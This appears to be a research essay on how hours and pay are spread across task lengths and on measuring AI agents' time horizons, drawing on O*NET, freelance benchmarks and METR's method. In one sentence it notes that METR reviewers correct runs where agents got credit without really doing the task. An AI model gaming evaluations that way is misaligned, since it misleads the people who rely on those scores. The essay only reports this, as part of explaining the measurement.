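The worked example started by counting every instance of a task. O\*NET lists each task once, however often people do it, and the hackathon's 80% is a share of the tasks on that list. A customer service agent's list might include "answer enquiries" and "write a procedures manual" as one line each, though the agent answers forty enquiries a day and writes a manual every other year. Counting by the list therefore underweights short, frequent tasks. This effect is opposite to size bias and could cancel it.

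The hours a worker spends on a listed task are its length multiplied by its frequency. Suppose that frequency falls as length to the power *a*, and that hourly pay rises as length to the power *b*. The pay going to a listed task is then proportional to *t* × *t*<sup>−*a*</sup> × *t<sup>b</sup>*, so the formula applies with

$$k = 1 - a + b$$

If *a* is 1, a task that takes ten times as long comes up a tenth as often, so every listed task takes up the same total number of hours. Leaving pay aside, *k* is then 0, and if 80% of listed tasks are short, short tasks also take up 80% of hours. If frequency doesn't depend on length, *a* is 0, and the shares fall to the 51% and 21% in the worked example. Any wage premium for long tasks raises *k* and lowers the share of pay that goes to short ones. The next section reviews the evidence on such a premium.

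Every calculation in the table starts from a list in which 80% of tasks take eight hours or less. The table's wage premium is invented.

| Assumption about listed tasks | *k* | Share within 8 hours, median 4 hours | Share within 8 hours, median 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours; frequency falls in proportion to length | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Pay; as above, with hourly pay 10% higher for each doubling of length | 0.14 | 77% | 73% |
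| Hours; frequency falls with the square root of length | 0.5 | 67% | 51% |
| Hours; frequency unrelated to length | 1 | 51% | 21% |
| Pay; as above, with hourly pay 10% higher for each doubling of length | 1.14 | 46% | 15% |

Part of the offset is arithmetic. Full-time employees work about the same number of hours a year whether their tasks are long or short. If an engineer's tasks take ten times as long as a receptionist's, and both jobs list the same number of tasks, the engineer can do only about a tenth as many. Differences in task length between occupations therefore do not push *k* above 0 unless the occupations with longer tasks also employ more people. The value of *k* depends mainly on whether the long tasks within a job take up more of the worker's time than the short ones.

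Task frequencies vary enough to offset a wide range of task lengths. O\*NET's survey answers run from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", a ratio of about 2,000. In the MIT survey, the 99th percentile of task length is roughly 400 to 1,200 times the 1st. These ranges don't show whether the rare tasks are the long ones. Testing that requires the frequency and length of the same tasks.

### An estimate of time shares

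Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to supply both in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*. They estimated the time share, or fraction of a worker's hours, that each of nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks takes up across 876 occupations. Measuring how much of a working day AI affects requires such figures, and Anthropic's measure of "effective AI coverage" uses its own.

Their frequencies come from O\*NET's survey of workers. They converted "hourly or more" to seven times a day, "several times daily" to two and "daily" to one, and used government figures on working hours to turn rarer answers into fractions. They then averaged the answers, counting workers who never do a task as zero. Dental hygienists, for example, clean deposits from teeth about six times a day and run a community health clinic about once every thousand days.

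The team first asked a language model how long each task takes, but the answers, multiplied by the frequencies, added up to more hours than people work. This is a reason for caution about other model-generated lengths, although inflated frequencies could also have caused the excess. The team then asked GPT-5.2 only which of two tasks takes longer, for every pair of tasks in each occupation. They discarded pairs without a clear answer and used the rest to rank the tasks with the Copeland method, a voting rule that orders candidates by their head-to-head wins.

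A linear program, a standard way to find the best values that satisfy a set of linear constraints, then turned each ranking into lengths. With *f<sub>i</sub>* for how many times a day workers do task *i*, and *t<sub>i</sub>* for its length in hours, the program for one occupation is

$$\max \; (t_{\text{longest}} - t_{\text{shortest}})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_i f_i t_i = 7, \qquad t_i \ge t_j + \varepsilon \;\text{ if } i \text{ ranks above } j, \qquad t_i \ge 0$$

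The first constraint makes the listed tasks fill a seven-hour day, which leaves an hour of the usual eight for breaks and unlisted work. The second keeps the task lengths in the model's order, with a gap of at least ε between neighbours. For 64% of occupations, the ranking could not fit into seven hours with those gaps, so the team removed ranking constraints one at a time, starting with the shortest task, until a solution existed.

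To check the rankings, they recruited workers from five occupations through Prolific and asked them to compare pairs of tasks from their own jobs. Of 86 participants, 52 passed the attention and comprehension checks, leaving 10 or 11 in each occupation. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if the rankings agree on half of the pairs.

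| Occupation | Program's ranking against the workers' combined ranking (τ) | Average individual worker against the combined ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Lawyers | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Software developers | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A τ of 0.50 means the rankings agree on three quarters of the pairs, and 0.66 means they agree on 83%. The result for customer service representatives narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Overall, the program's ranking agrees with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's does, which is as much as one could reasonably expect. But a ranking doesn't show how much longer one task takes than another. The workers could agree with the program that preparing a brief takes longer than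 a client meeting but disagree about whether it takes three times as long or thirty.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.54 between their task lengths and those Claude inferred from its conversations. This is not fully independent evidence, since they discarded comparisons in which the model's confidence was below 70%, a cut-off they had chosen partly because it gave the best match with the Claude-based figures.

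### What changes when time replaces tasks

The time shares matter a lot in some occupations. In the table, a task counts as exposed to AI if a language model could cut the time it takes by about half or more. Tasks that O\*NET classes as supplemental get half weight in the share of tasks.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
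| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Many of a massage therapist's tasks are office work, such as writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere, but massage therapists spend most of the day giving massages. Actuaries have several tasks that must be done in person, such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, but by this estimate they spend nearly all their time on analysis and calculation. Of the 25 occupations most exposed to AI, 11 drop off the list when exposure is measured by time spent instead of number of tasks. Nine of those 11 are clerical or customer service jobs, and several of the occupations that replace them, such as economists and statisticians, are analytical.

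None of this shows how long the tasks are. A worker can spend three hours a day on a task by taking 36 five-minute calls or by completing a 60-hour report every 20 working days. An AI system limited to tasks of an hour or less could take over all of the calls but none of the report, unless somebody divided the report into shorter tasks. The actuary's 89% may consist largely of work that such a system cannot finish, while the massage therapist's 16% probably consists mostly of short tasks.

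The program produces a length for each task, but the spread of those lengths depends heavily on how the program works, which is a problem for sorting hours directly by length. In an invented example, a job has three tasks, ranked from longest to shortest: a report every ten days, a meeting every day and four phone calls a day. The minimum gap between lengths is 15 minutes. Maximising the difference between the longest and shortest tasks gives the calls no time and the meeting 15 minutes, so the report takes 67.5 hours and fills 96% of the worker's time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried an objective that makes the smallest time share as large as possible. In this example, it would give each task a third of the worker's time, and the report would take 23 hours.

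Real occupations have more tasks, and their constraints leave much less freedom. The team found that the choice between the two objectives made no substantial difference to exposure. They also searched for the solution furthest from the one they had chosen. The average distance between the two, measured as a straight line across all tasks, was 1.5 hours a day, equivalent to moving about an hour a day from one task to another. That is tolerable for time shares, but the distance was 6 hours in the worst case.

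In most occupations, the required gaps use up the seven hours, so the objective has little influence. The task lengths are then probably close to evenly spaced, with the spacing dependent on ε, whereas measured task lengths tend to grow by multiples, with a few tasks many times longer than the rest. This distortion may not affect the time shares much, but a distribution of lengths from the program would partly reflect the researchers' choice of gap.

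Two other features of the method narrow the range of task lengths. For a task that needs several sessions, such as writing a book, the instructions to GPT-5.2 defined one instance as the time a worker spends making meaningful progress in a day. A six-month project and a one-day project may therefore look equally long. For short tasks, O\*NET's frequency scale stops at "hourly or more", which the team counted as seven times a day. A cashier who serves 200 customers a day is therefore counted as serving seven, and if that task fills the day, each customer appears to take an hour.

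### Frequency without length

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, treated all tasks within an occupation as equally long so that they didn't have to estimate lengths. They converted O\*NET's frequency answers into occurrences per year, from 1 for "yearly" to 2,080 for "hourly or more", then divided each task's total by the occupation's total, which gave shares for 11,775 tasks. On average, the three most frequent tasks account for about 31% of an occupation's total, so even this rough measure shows that work is concentrated in a few tasks.

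The method does not account for how long each task takes. Farm labour contractors, for example, pay workers' wages about 343 times a year and transport or direct workers to their sites about 116 times, so the method assigns 17% of their working time to paying wages and 6% to transport. But if driving a crew to a distant field takes two hours and a round of payments takes twenty minutes, transport takes about twice as much time as paying wages.

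Bouquet and Sheffi argued that this causes little error overall, because task lengths are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, while annual frequencies differ by up to 2,080 to one. To test the assumption, they made every non-routine task twice as long as every routine one, and the original shares explained 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares. When they made non-routine tasks five times as long, the figure fell to 56%. The test is mild, because it leaves all non-routine tasks equally long. The ten-to-one limit also seems much too low. In the MIT survey, a task at the 90th percentile takes 50 times as long as one at the 10th. Some of that gap is between occupations, but a single lawyer may easily take a five-minute call and write a fifty-hour brief in the same month.

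Weighting tasks by frequency alone overstates the share of short work. If frequency is inversely proportional to length, each listed task should get the same weight, but frequency-only shares give it a weight of 1/*t*, which sets *k* at −1. In the illustrative example, the share of work within eight hours would then appear to be 95% or 99% instead of 80%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found little relation between tasks' rankings by frequency and by estimated time. The correlation was significant in only 131 of 876 occupations, where it was negative on average, so rarer tasks tended to take longer. If the time estimates are roughly right, frequency in those occupations does not fall quite fast enough to cancel length, and *k* is somewhat above 0.

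Despite this weakness, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses frequency-based shares as approximate shares of working time in an index of AI exposure for 923 occupations. In one version of the index, 30.1 million US workers are in occupations that score above one half. That number could shift noticeably if the weights accounted for how long tasks take, since occupations with a few long analytical tasks would score higher and those with many quick clerical tasks would score lower.

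Bouquet and Sheffi measured shares of pay as well as hours. Tasks that could be sped up by at least half with AI built into other software made up 42% of labour but 51% of the wage bill. Tasks that AI could not speed up this much made up 43% of labour and 34% of the wage bill. The nine-percentage-point gap is large enough to matter, but it comes entirely from differences in pay between occupations. Within each occupation, the calculation assigns every hour the same pay, whether a lawyer spends it filing or arguing in court, so it could not detect a premium for the longer parts of a job.

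### The missing estimate

No published estimate appears to break down the economy's hours or wages by the length of the task instance. Tadepalli's figures come nearest, but they cover only software tasks that researchers designed or developers selected. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, is broader and includes professionals' reports of how long each task takes. A quarter of the tasks take two hours or less, half take four or less, and three quarters take eight or less. The longest takes 605 hours. OpenAI published only summary figures for these times, so outsiders cannot add up the hours. If the times follow a lognormal distribution and each task comes up equally often, the 75% of tasks that take eight hours or less would account for about 36% of the hours.

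Better averages for each O\*NET task would not be enough, because the longest instances of a broadly worded task may account for most of its hours. Averages also give the wrong total hours when task length and frequency are correlated, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one worker completes ten half-hour claims a day and another completes five one-hour claims. Each spends five hours on claims, but multiplying the average number of claims by the average length gives more than five and a half hours. Correcting this requires records of how often each worker does each task and how long it takes them, and nobody has those for all O\*NET occupations.

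Bouquet and Sheffi suggest calibrating task lengths with data such as the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent a day. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that its categories are too coarse to distinguish work tasks. Finer categories would help with short tasks, but a one-day diary would still record a morning's work on a six-month project as four hours.

A suitable dataset would follow workers for months and mark which sessions belong to the same piece of work. Law firms and consultancies already keep similar records because they bill clients by the hour for each matter. Their billing rates would also give a rough measure of value. For most other occupations, researchers would have to collect the records. Before adding up hours, they would also have to decide what counts as one piece of work, as in law, where it could be a brief or the whole lawsuit.

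## Whether longer work is worth more per hour

If an hour spent on a long task is worth more than an hour spent on a short one, counting hours understates the value lost to a limit on task length. The table in the last section assumed that hourly pay rises by 10% with each doubling of task length, a figure invented for the example. Attempts to measure the real premium began well before AI, with a theory about what people think their jobs should pay.

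### The time-span of discretion

In the 1950s Elliott Jaques consulted for Glacier Metals, a British maker of metal parts whose employees often quarrelled over pay differences. The company used job evaluation, in which raters score each job on factors such as skill, effort and responsibility, and convert the total into a wage. Jaques wanted to replace these factors with one number, the "time-span of discretion". This is roughly the length of the longest task that a manager trusts someone in the job to do on their own judgement. He claimed that it predicts "felt-fair pay", the amount that people in the job consider fair.

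Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969) tested the method in factories around San Francisco and described it in *Measurement of Responsibility*. An analyst asks a manager to list the tasks in a subordinate's job. Each task needs a definite objective, a start date and a target completion date. Training a set number of operators to a given standard within a year qualifies, but "sell our product" doesn't. The time-span of a task is the calendar time from its assignment to its target date. When someone has several tasks in progress at once, the job's time-span is that of the longest task.

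Many simpler jobs have no useful target dates, so the analyst works out how long slightly poor work could go on before a supervisor noticed. Jaques gave the example of a clerk who checks invoices. The manager can't say what counts as slow, so the analyst suggests figures, such as one or fifty a day, until he learns that the manager expects 30 to 35. A clerk who averages 28 or 29 would be noticeably behind only after about two weeks, so the job's time-span is about two weeks, even though some invoices take seconds to check.

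Time-span is quite different from task length because it includes waiting and depends on a job's longest task, however little of the worker's time that task takes. Jaques found that a plant manager had projects of two, three and five years, such as installing equipment and extending the plant. Running the plant took far more of the manager's time, but Laner and colleagues found no task in that work longer than about a year and a half. In Jaques's theory, the five-year project sets the fair rate for all of the manager's hours, including those spent on the telephone. A system limited to short tasks could take over many of these highly paid hours and still be unable to do the five-year project that justifies the rate.

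### Support for Jaques, and objections

Laner and colleagues accepted that time-spans rise with rank. They also reported that people in very different jobs with similar time-spans name similar amounts as fair pay, apparently even in different countries. Richardson, in *Fair Pay and Work*, reported a direct relationship between time-span and felt-fair pay at the Honeywell Corporation. A thesis summarised by the GO Society, which distributes work on Jaques's ideas, found that time-span correlated at 0.96 with actual pay and 0.93 with the ranking of roles at two workplaces. Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, found that, among 152 public employees, the amount of work, as Jaques conceived it, predicted actual pay, and that felt-fair pay was stable over three months.

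A correlation of 0.96 is very high, but it is weaker evidence in a hierarchy than it would be elsewhere, because senior people have longer projects, higher pay and more subordinates, so all of these correlate with one another. A better test would compare people of the same rank whose longest tasks differ.

The theory worked least well on the factory floor. Glacier's own wage earners refused to let time-span replace job evaluation, even as a trial. Competent analysts measured different time-spans for the same jobs, and Laner and colleagues knew of no analyst who would fully defend even his own measurements of the simplest roles. Felt-fair pay also varied most among jobs with short time-spans. Laner and colleagues inferred that workers expect pay to also reflect things like physical effort, qualifications and experience. The link between length and pay is thus weakest in jobs that consist mainly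 of short tasks, where a premium for longer work would have to appear as lower pay.

Managers' jobs raised a different problem, because the result depends on the single longest task. If the interview covers only the running of the plant and misses all of the plant manager's longer projects, the measured time-span falls from five years to one and a half. Jaques originally required analysts to check the manager's list of tasks against the subordinate's own account, but his later method made this optional. Other researchers also found time-span hard to measure, which limited the theory's use.

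Even a reliable measure would not settle what employers are paying for. Jaques himself suggested that wages are a fixed percentage of the resources an employee controls, and that this percentage is the interest rate at which the employer can borrow. One of the three Berkeley researchers proposed measuring those resources directly, by adding up the staff time, equipment and supplies that a subordinate can commit before anyone checks. Someone in charge of a five-year project usually controls more money than someone in charge of a five-day one. If employers pay for the money at stake, a short task can be as valuable as a long one, as when a currency trader risks millions on a decision that takes a minute.

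### Wages and the length of tasks brought to Claude

Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic studied 100,000 conversations and found a correlation of 0.8 between an occupational group's average hourly wage and the average length of its tasks in the sample. Management tasks averaged two hours and would have cost $133 in labour, while food preparation tasks averaged half an hour and would have cost $8. These figures imply hourly pay of roughly $66 and $16, so the management tasks were four times as long and their hourly pay was about four times as high. If this difference were a premium for length, hourly pay would double each time a task doubled in length, a far larger premium than the 10% in the invented example.

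The comparison can't support that reading, because Tamkin and McCrory, like Bouquet and Sheffi, gave each occupation one average wage. The correlation could arise even if length made no difference to pay within any job. Managers and lawyers also differ from kitchen staff in education, experience and the licences they need, all of which affect wages.

Higher pay may also lead to longer tasks. A law firm that pays a partner several times as much as a paralegal has good reason to give the paralegal the filing and the quick searches, which leaves the partner with longer tasks. Across occupations, this would produce the same correlation between pay and task length as a premium for long work.

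The choice of tasks matters too, since people brought Claude tasks they expected it to help with. The MIT survey's results were somewhat different. Engineering and computing tasks took longer on average than management tasks and about twice as long as legal ones, even though management and law are the best-paid groups in Tamkin and McCrory's data. Well-paid work in the survey still tends to take longer than badly paid work, but among the professions, some of the best-paid have shorter tasks.

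### Freelance projects with a price

Project prices are better evidence on this question, because each price covers a whole piece of work and can vary within an occupation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including animated advertisements, architectural plans, browser games and data dashboards. The freelancers reported how long each project took and what they earned or would charge for it. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633. Together, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work at about $23 an hour.

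On logarithmic scales, price and hours have a correlation of 0.785. That shows that longer projects cost more, as one would expect, but not whether they cost more *per hour*. For that one needs the slope, which is the percentage by which price rises when length rises by 1%. A slope above 1 means that longer projects pay more per hour. Mazeika and colleagues didn't publish the slope, but they found that both quantities are roughly lognormal, so it can be estimated. In a lognormal distribution the ratio of mean to median is *e*<sup>σ²/2</sup>, which gives a σ of 1.52 for price and 1.36 for hours. The slope is then

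$$0.785 \times \frac{1.52}{1.36} \approx 0.88$$

By this estimate, a project that takes twice as long sells for 1.84 times as much, so its hourly price is about 8% lower. But freelancers often gave round numbers, and random errors in the hours would make the slope look flatter than it is. In the extreme case where such errors account for all of the scatter, the true slope would be about 1.42, and the hourly price would rise by about a third each time the length doubled. The evidence is therefore compatible with anything from a small discount to a fairly large premium, and the invented 10% is well within that range.

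The same figures give a rough breakdown of the projects by length, using the last section's formula.

| Project takes no more than | Share of projects | Share of hours | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 39% | 5% | 7% |
| 40 hours | 82% | 33% | 39% |
| 200 hours | 98% | 77% | 82% |

Longer projects' share of the money is close to their share of the hours and very different from their share of the projects. This is probably the most useful thing the index shows about value and length, since the uncertainty about the hourly premium for longer work is small compared with the effect of counting hours instead of projects. The shares describe whole projects, many of which a freelancer could divide. They also aren't typical of all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require a team or conversations with the client, including project management, and they excluded most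 commercial writing because AI could already do much of it.

### What AI agents earn

When Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents in 2025, the best one, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Every other agent also earned a smaller share of the money than of the projects. This doesn't show that agents could manage only the small jobs. Manus completed only about six projects, and their average price of nearly $290 was above the median. A few projects picked at random would usually make up a smaller share of the money than of the projects too, because a few very expensive projects account for so much of the total.

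Later agents succeeded often enough to allow a better comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects. Success rates were flat or slightly higher for projects that had taken a person longer. Agents still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken people hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. If success is still unrelated to length, the projects Fable 5.2 completed could account for around two fifths of the total pay, rather than being just the cheapest two fifths of the projects.

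Freelance software shows a similar pattern. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 1,400 Upwork jobs that had paid a total of $1 million, ranging from $50 repairs to $32,000 features. OpenAI, which built the test, found no correlation between a job's price and how often models failed it, so easy, cheap jobs did not systematically inflate the share that models completed. This is unexpected, because higher-priced jobs should generally take more hours, and longer programming tasks are usually harder for AI. One possible reason is that a client who gets no acceptable offers has to raise the price, so price also reflects urgency and how many programmers are available.

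GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, shows the opposite pattern for success. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare the work of AI models with that of professionals without knowing which was which. The models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. Because longer tasks carry more of the value, those tasks probably made up a smaller share of the total value. The disagreement with the Remote Labor Index may come from the range of work in each. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, so length may be one of the main ways its tasks differ. The Remote Labor Index includes music, animation and engineering models, so the kind of work may matter more than its length there.

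GDPval can't show whether longer work is worth more per hour, because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated each task's value by multiplying its hours by the median wage in the occupation. Within an occupation, a ten-hour task is therefore worth ten times as much as a one-hour task. They described the average task as taking seven hours, although their summary figures for the full set give a mean of 8.6 hours and a value of $391. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year, but that total doesn't show how earnings divide between short and long tasks.

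### Is length where an agent's value comes from?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that much of an AI agent's practical value comes from the length of task it can finish. Tests made of short questions can then give a misleading impression that progress is slowing. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *n* steps without error with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. The number of steps at which it succeeds with probability *s* is

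$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. The improvement per step is less than one percentage point and would hardly show up on a short test, but it lets the model do tasks ten times as long.

How much those longer tasks are worth depends on how the money is distributed across task lengths. In the freelance projects, raising a limit from 8 hours to 40 would increase the share of money within it from 7% to 39%, and raising it to 200 hours would bring the share to 82%. Sinha and colleagues look right up to that point, but any further increase could add only the remaining 18%. In a call centre, a ten-minute limit might already cover most of the value.

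Length alone doesn't make work valuable. To isolate a model's ability to carry out a plan, Sinha and colleagues gave it the plan and all the facts it needed. The model looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total over many turns. The experiment is sensible, but a spreadsheet can add up the same numbers almost for free. Finishing a thousand steps is valuable when a client would otherwise have to pay somebody to do them.

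Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman took nearly the opposite view of long-range ability in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), arguing that the advantage of superior intelligence shrinks as the horizon grows. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but not the weather on a day several months away, because small uncertainties grow too large for anyone to predict the outcome. Barak and Edelman expected business and politics to be similar. They also pointed out that chief executives and politicians, whose jobs involve long-range strategy, don't score exceptionally high on cognitive tests compared with other professionals. They concluded that people might get many of AI's benefits from systems with only short-term goals, and keep the long-term decisions for themselves.

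One reply is that a small advantage can be worth a great deal when the stakes are large. If a chief executive's choice of strategy makes a $10 billion company just 0.1% more valuable, that choice is worth $10 million. Shareholders could reasonably pay a lot for that skill even if luck decides most of the outcome, and a short-term system would not replace it. This fits Jaques's observation that pay rises with the resources under a person's control. It is also consistent with Barak and Edelman's claim about prediction, which concerns how much better one strategist can be than another, not how much the difference is worth.

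The weather comparison also leaves out much of what makes ordinary work long. An engineer who spends eight months on a bridge has to keep the later drawings consistent with the early choices, but doesn't have to forecast the world eight months ahead. Chaos doesn't limit the value of that consistency, and an assistant that forgets the early choices is worse at maintaining it, however good its short-term judgement. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore more persuasive for corporate strategy, which takes up a small part of the economy's working hours, than for engineering, software and other long projects that are difficult mostly because their parts must be kept consistent.

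## What an AI system's time horizon measures

The formula for the reachable share depends on *r(t)*, the probability that an AI system completes a task of length *t*. Most forecasts take *r(t)* from METR's time horizons. METR measures them almost entirely on software work, so using them for the whole economy means assuming that an hour of programming is about as hard for an AI system as an hour of anything else.

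### How METR calculates a horizon

METR begins with a suite of self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and results that a program can score. Nearly all come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), and the longest take people about 30 hours.

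METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

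AI agents receive the same instructions and tools. METR tries each model on a few practice tasks to find the software setup that suits it, then runs it six times on every test task, with limits on text and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got credit without really doing the task, and change those scores.

The last step fits a logistic curve to the results. If *p* is the probability of success on a task of length *t*, the curve is

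$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

A higher *α* means a more capable agent, and *β* is how fast the (logarithmic) odds of success fall with each doubling of length. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, and at 80% it is ln 4, so the two horizons are

$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad t_{80} = t_{50} \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. That corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by roughly 45%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours and would finish a fifth of 60-hour tasks. The true slope is in dispute, as the next section explains.

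An agent with a two-hour horizon, which is not its running time, tends to succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the agents, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. This helps an employer, who can find out which two-hour tasks an agent handles and give it only those, but it also means that rerunning a failed task will often not help.

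An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do any job with an eight-hour day. METR explicitly rejects that reading because most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score.

### From under an hour to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months for six years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Progress has been faster since then, though the estimates have become much rougher.

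Time horizon estimates can be rough. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she did not take the specific number literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and the model was completing most of them. When an agent fails only a handful of tasks, one failure more or fewer can move the point where the curve crosses 50% by many hours. The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the January suite. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

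Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with this in the update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by using a suite of more open-ended and far longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays an account by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times for a seven-month doubling time.

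| METR's estimate | Model | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Faisal |

If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon in the table doubled about 5.6 times in 20 months, or once every 3.6 months. The agreement with the reported pace is reassuring, though METR changed its tasks twice during that time. Even people close to the work expected slower growth. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

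The growth rate of time horizons is much better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. Including them makes the tasks look longer and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks look shorter than they should, which could alter the trend. This bias has not been tested.

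A factor of 2.3 hardly matters when forecasting when agents will manage month-long tasks, since at the recent pace it amounts to a little over four months. It matters more when estimating the share of work agents can do today, because a published limit of 40 hours could actually be 17 or 92.

### The ruler outside software

Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. When Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR applied the method to other domains in 2025, they found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent operates programs by looking at the screen and clicking. Horizons seemed to grow at similar rates across domains. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

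A difference of that size outweighs most of the other uncertainties. If an agent's horizon were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, a 12-hour software horizon would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes of visual computer use. A lognormal fit to the MIT survey of workers puts about 80% of task instances within 12 hours but only about 10% within 18 minutes. The survey covered text-based work, so neither the software horizon nor the visual one fits its tasks exactly. Still, anyone who applies a software horizon to an economy-wide list of task lengths is implicitly choosing the 80% figure over the 10% one.

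Chess is an extreme case in the other direction. A good chess engine picks better moves than a grandmaster who has a week to think, so its horizon for that task is practically unlimited, but it can't do other tasks, such as writing an email. Its strength at chess also doesn't show that it can stay coherent for long. Two people may hold a plan in mind throughout a six-hour game, but the next move depends only on the position on the board and a few facts such as whether each side may still castle. An engine that kept no other record of the game would play about as well. Human time measures how hard the game is for people, and people find it hard partly for reasons that don't apply to the engine.

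In some domains, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether an AI system will succeed. Kwa and Cheng found a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and concluded that the time horizon was not a sound measure there. One likely reason is that a person has to watch an hour of video to answer a question that may be easy once the right moment appears. The agent's difficulty is in seeing what happens, which is not necessarily harder in a longer video.

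Even in programming, METR's task times are often longer than someone who already knows the code would need, because its human testers come to each task without knowing the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Surveys of workers, by contrast, presumably record the times of people who know their jobs. If newcomers took three times as long (an invented figure), a 12-hour horizon would correspond to four hours of an experienced employee's time, and the share of the MIT survey's instances within it would fall from about 80% to 59%. Which tasks an employer can hand over also depends on whether an agent could acquire the missing context.

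### Clean tasks and judgment

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their suite. In later work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole, as a colleague might, than when a program scored it. A project's owner might still send back code that passes every automatic test.

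Developers improve their models through reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. Tasks also need to be automatically scorable to suit METR's suite. The suite therefore overrepresents the kind of work on which models have been improving fastest, and a rising time horizon may be weak evidence of progress on tasks whose results take months to judge, such as choosing a research direction.

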